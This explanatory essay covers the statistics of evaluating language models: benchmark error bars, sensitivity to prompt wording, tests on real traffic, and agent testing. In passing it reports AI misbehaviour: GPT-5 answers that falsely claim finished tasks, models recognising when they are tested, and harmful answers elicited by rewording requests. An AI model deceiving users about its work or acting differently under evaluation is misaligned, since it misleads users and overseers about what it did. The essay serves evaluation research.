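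### Error bars on benchmark scores

Most published figures for language models are average scores on a benchmark, a fixed list of questions. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook chapter *Validity* gives the example of a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly. People report the score because they expect it to generalise, and hardly anyone cares about those 500 questions in particular.

Evan Miller (2024) states the assumption behind this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. He treats the questions as random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population", much like Fisher's hypothetical population, so the usual standard error for a random sample applies. For 430 out of 500, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 3 points either way.

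Part of that error comes from the choice of questions and part from the sampling of answers. Evan Miller works through a case in which the questions' chances of a correct answer are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The choice of questions then contributes a variance of 1/12 and the answers 1/6. Asking each question *K* times divides the 1/6 by *K* but leaves the 1/12 alone. For a benchmark of 100 questions, this gives the following standard errors:

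| Answers per question | For these 100 questions | For new questions from the same pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 points | 5.0 points |
| 6 | 1.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 100 | 0.4 points | 2.9 points |

More computing can make the score on these 100 questions as precise as anyone wants, but it can't reduce the error for new questions below 2.9 points.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the listed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The full publication also tries a statistical model that estimates the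 difficulty of each question. On results from 22 language models, this gave narrower error bars for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions about the questions.

Confusing a model's score on a fixed set of problems with its expected score on new ones can produce an error bar that is wrong for both. Suppose a model always solves 50 of 100 problems and never solves the other 50, and a tester runs each problem ten times. Treating the 1,000 results as independent gives a standard error of 1.6 points. The correct figure is zero for these 100 problems, because every repetition gives the same score, and 5 points for new problems from the same pool. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, cites a study of code-writing tests by Zhou and colleagues in which the usual interval was about twice as wide as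 it should have been for the fixed problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones.

Ye's own intervals are valid for a fixed benchmark of any size, whatever the model's chance of solving each problem. Extending them to new problems makes them about twice as wide as those from a leading approximate method. Ye also shows that some quantities can be bounded on only one side, such as the share of problems a model could ever solve. If a model fails a problem in all 100 attempts, its chance of solving it may be zero or just small, so the data give only a lower bound on that share.

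Related questions reduce precision further, as consecutive pictures from a street camera do. In DROP, a reading test, several questions refer to the same passage. When Evan Miller allowed for this, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34, as if the test had only about a ninth as many questions. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such calculations, warns that the same model's scores can differ between two runs by more than the published gap between two models.

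The usual formula for error bars assumes that averages follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Position* that this usually makes the error bars far too small on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, the formula gives a standard error of zero for a model that gets 30 out of 30 questions right, although its error rate could easily be several per cent. The paper recommends other methods, including Bayesian ones.

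All these corrections improve the calculations for sampling from a pool, but they can't establish that the questions were sampled at random or that messages from the delivery company's customers come from the same pool. Benchmark writers choose questions that interest them and have clear answers, so they would be unlikely to include a message like "still nothing, its my mums birthday tmrw".

### The same question in other words

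Even a fixed list of questions leaves the wording open. Melanie Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and separators, and the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B varied by up to 76 percentage points. That was the largest difference they found, and the model is now old, so the figure doesn't show the typical effect in current systems. But it is far larger than the usual error bar on a benchmark score, which treats the format as fixed.

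Angell and colleagues measured a similar effect on harmful answers. They had Grok-3, another language model, reword each request in 25 ordinary ways, without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. For Qwen2.5-7B it rose from 0.02% to 45%.

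These examples show the worst of 25 wordings, so they illustrate the range rather than the average. Probabilities as low as one in a million are hard to confirm, because Angell and colleagues' direct checks used only 10,000 answers per request. The high probabilities are more certain, because plain sampling quickly produced harmful answers to the worst rewrites.

The failure rate for "the same question" depends on how its wordings are weighted. If one of 25 wordings fails 19% of the time and the others never fail, weighting them equally gives a failure rate of 0.76%. If only one person in 1,000 uses the bad wording, the rate is 0.019%, which is 40 times lower.

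Testers can at least measure whether a model does better on a benchmark's published wording than on new wordings of the same questions. *CleanScore* (2026) compares each original question with several newly written versions. If a model gets the original right but only three out of four new versions, the original wording's advantage is 0.25, and the audit averages this over the benchmark. A large average might mean that the model saw the originals in training, although *CleanScore* warns that the average alone doesn't prove it. Auditing every question removes the error from sampling questions, but the result still depends on who wrote the new versions.

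### Samples of real traffic

When the query distribution is unknown, the most direct approach is to test on messages that people have sent. A random sample of last month's messages has the right proportions of topics, typing errors and tones of voice. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage or a small trial release.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that 2.1% of the model's answers were deceptive, such as claims to have finished a task it had not done, down from 4.8% for the earlier model o3. The conversations were meant to represent real ChatGPT traffic. *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations*, published by OpenAI researchers in late 2025, describes taking old conversations, removing the last answer and having a new model write it instead. A developer can then compare the two models on the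 same real prompts before releasing the new one. Real conversations also make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested.

Rare topics still need separate tests. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts, so a random sample of 10,000 messages would include about five. OpenAI therefore tested its models on deliberately difficult conversations about such topics, and cautioned that the resulting error rates did not represent average traffic. A developer could estimate an overall error rate by weighting each topic's error rate by its share of traffic, as in the example of dark and blurred pictures, but would have to measure those rates on typical conversations about each topic.

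Each answer also has to be judged a failure or not, and when there are millions of answers, another model usually does the judging. Suppose 100 of a million answers are failures, and the judge finds 90 of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 good answers. It flags about 1,090 answers, of which about 1,000 are fine. People can check all the flagged answers, but to find the ten missed failures they would have to search through nearly a million unflagged ones.

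Past traffic also leaves out some of the people and uses that matter most. Customers who don't let the developer use their conversations may ask about different things from those who do. A company that adds the chatbot to a medical service brings in patients whose messages are not in the log. As models improve, people also give them tasks that few had tried before, such as repairing a large program.

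People who look for failures change their messages in response to the model. If a developer blocks a trick that worked last month, the log still includes it but doesn't yet include the trick people will try next. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that people may use models in new settings. They propose that developers keep measuring elicitation probabilities after release and update the forecast as the traffic changes. This helps with gradual changes, but a successful trick can spread before the next update.

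### When the model creates its own inputs

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by running programs or editing files. After the first instruction, most of what it reads is the result of its own earlier actions. Its input distribution therefore depends on the agent as well as its users, and a new version of the agent changes that distribution even if every user types the same thing.

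Testing a new agent by replaying an old agent's logs can completely miss mistakes caused by earlier mistakes. Suppose the new agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps until its first mistake, and in 20% of steps afterwards because it builds on wrong results. If the old agent never made such mistakes, its log contains only situations in which everything has gone well. A test on that log gives an error rate of 1%, or an average of 0.5 mistakes in a 50-step task. Working on its own, the new agent would average about 2.5 mistakes per task.

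A conversation has the same problem on a smaller scale, because a customer's second message depends on the first answer. Angell and colleagues explain that extending their method to conversations requires a model of how users respond. The developer can calculate how likely the language model is to give each answer, but has to guess what the user would write next. If a simulated customer politely repeats the question while real ones get angry or leave, the estimated failure rate may differ from the rate with real customers.

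The developer can instead run the new agent on complete tasks in a copy of its working environment, where it faces the consequences of its own mistakes. Each full task counts as one test. Princeton's *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on a draft NIST guide, uses more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models to argue that accuracy alone is not enough to judge an agent's reliability. The comment describes its results as preliminary but consistent with field reports of a gap between agents' benchmark scores and their performance in actual use. Complete runs remove the error from replaying another agent's log, but the developer still has to choose the starting tasks, and the copied environment has to react as the real one would, including the other people and programs in it.
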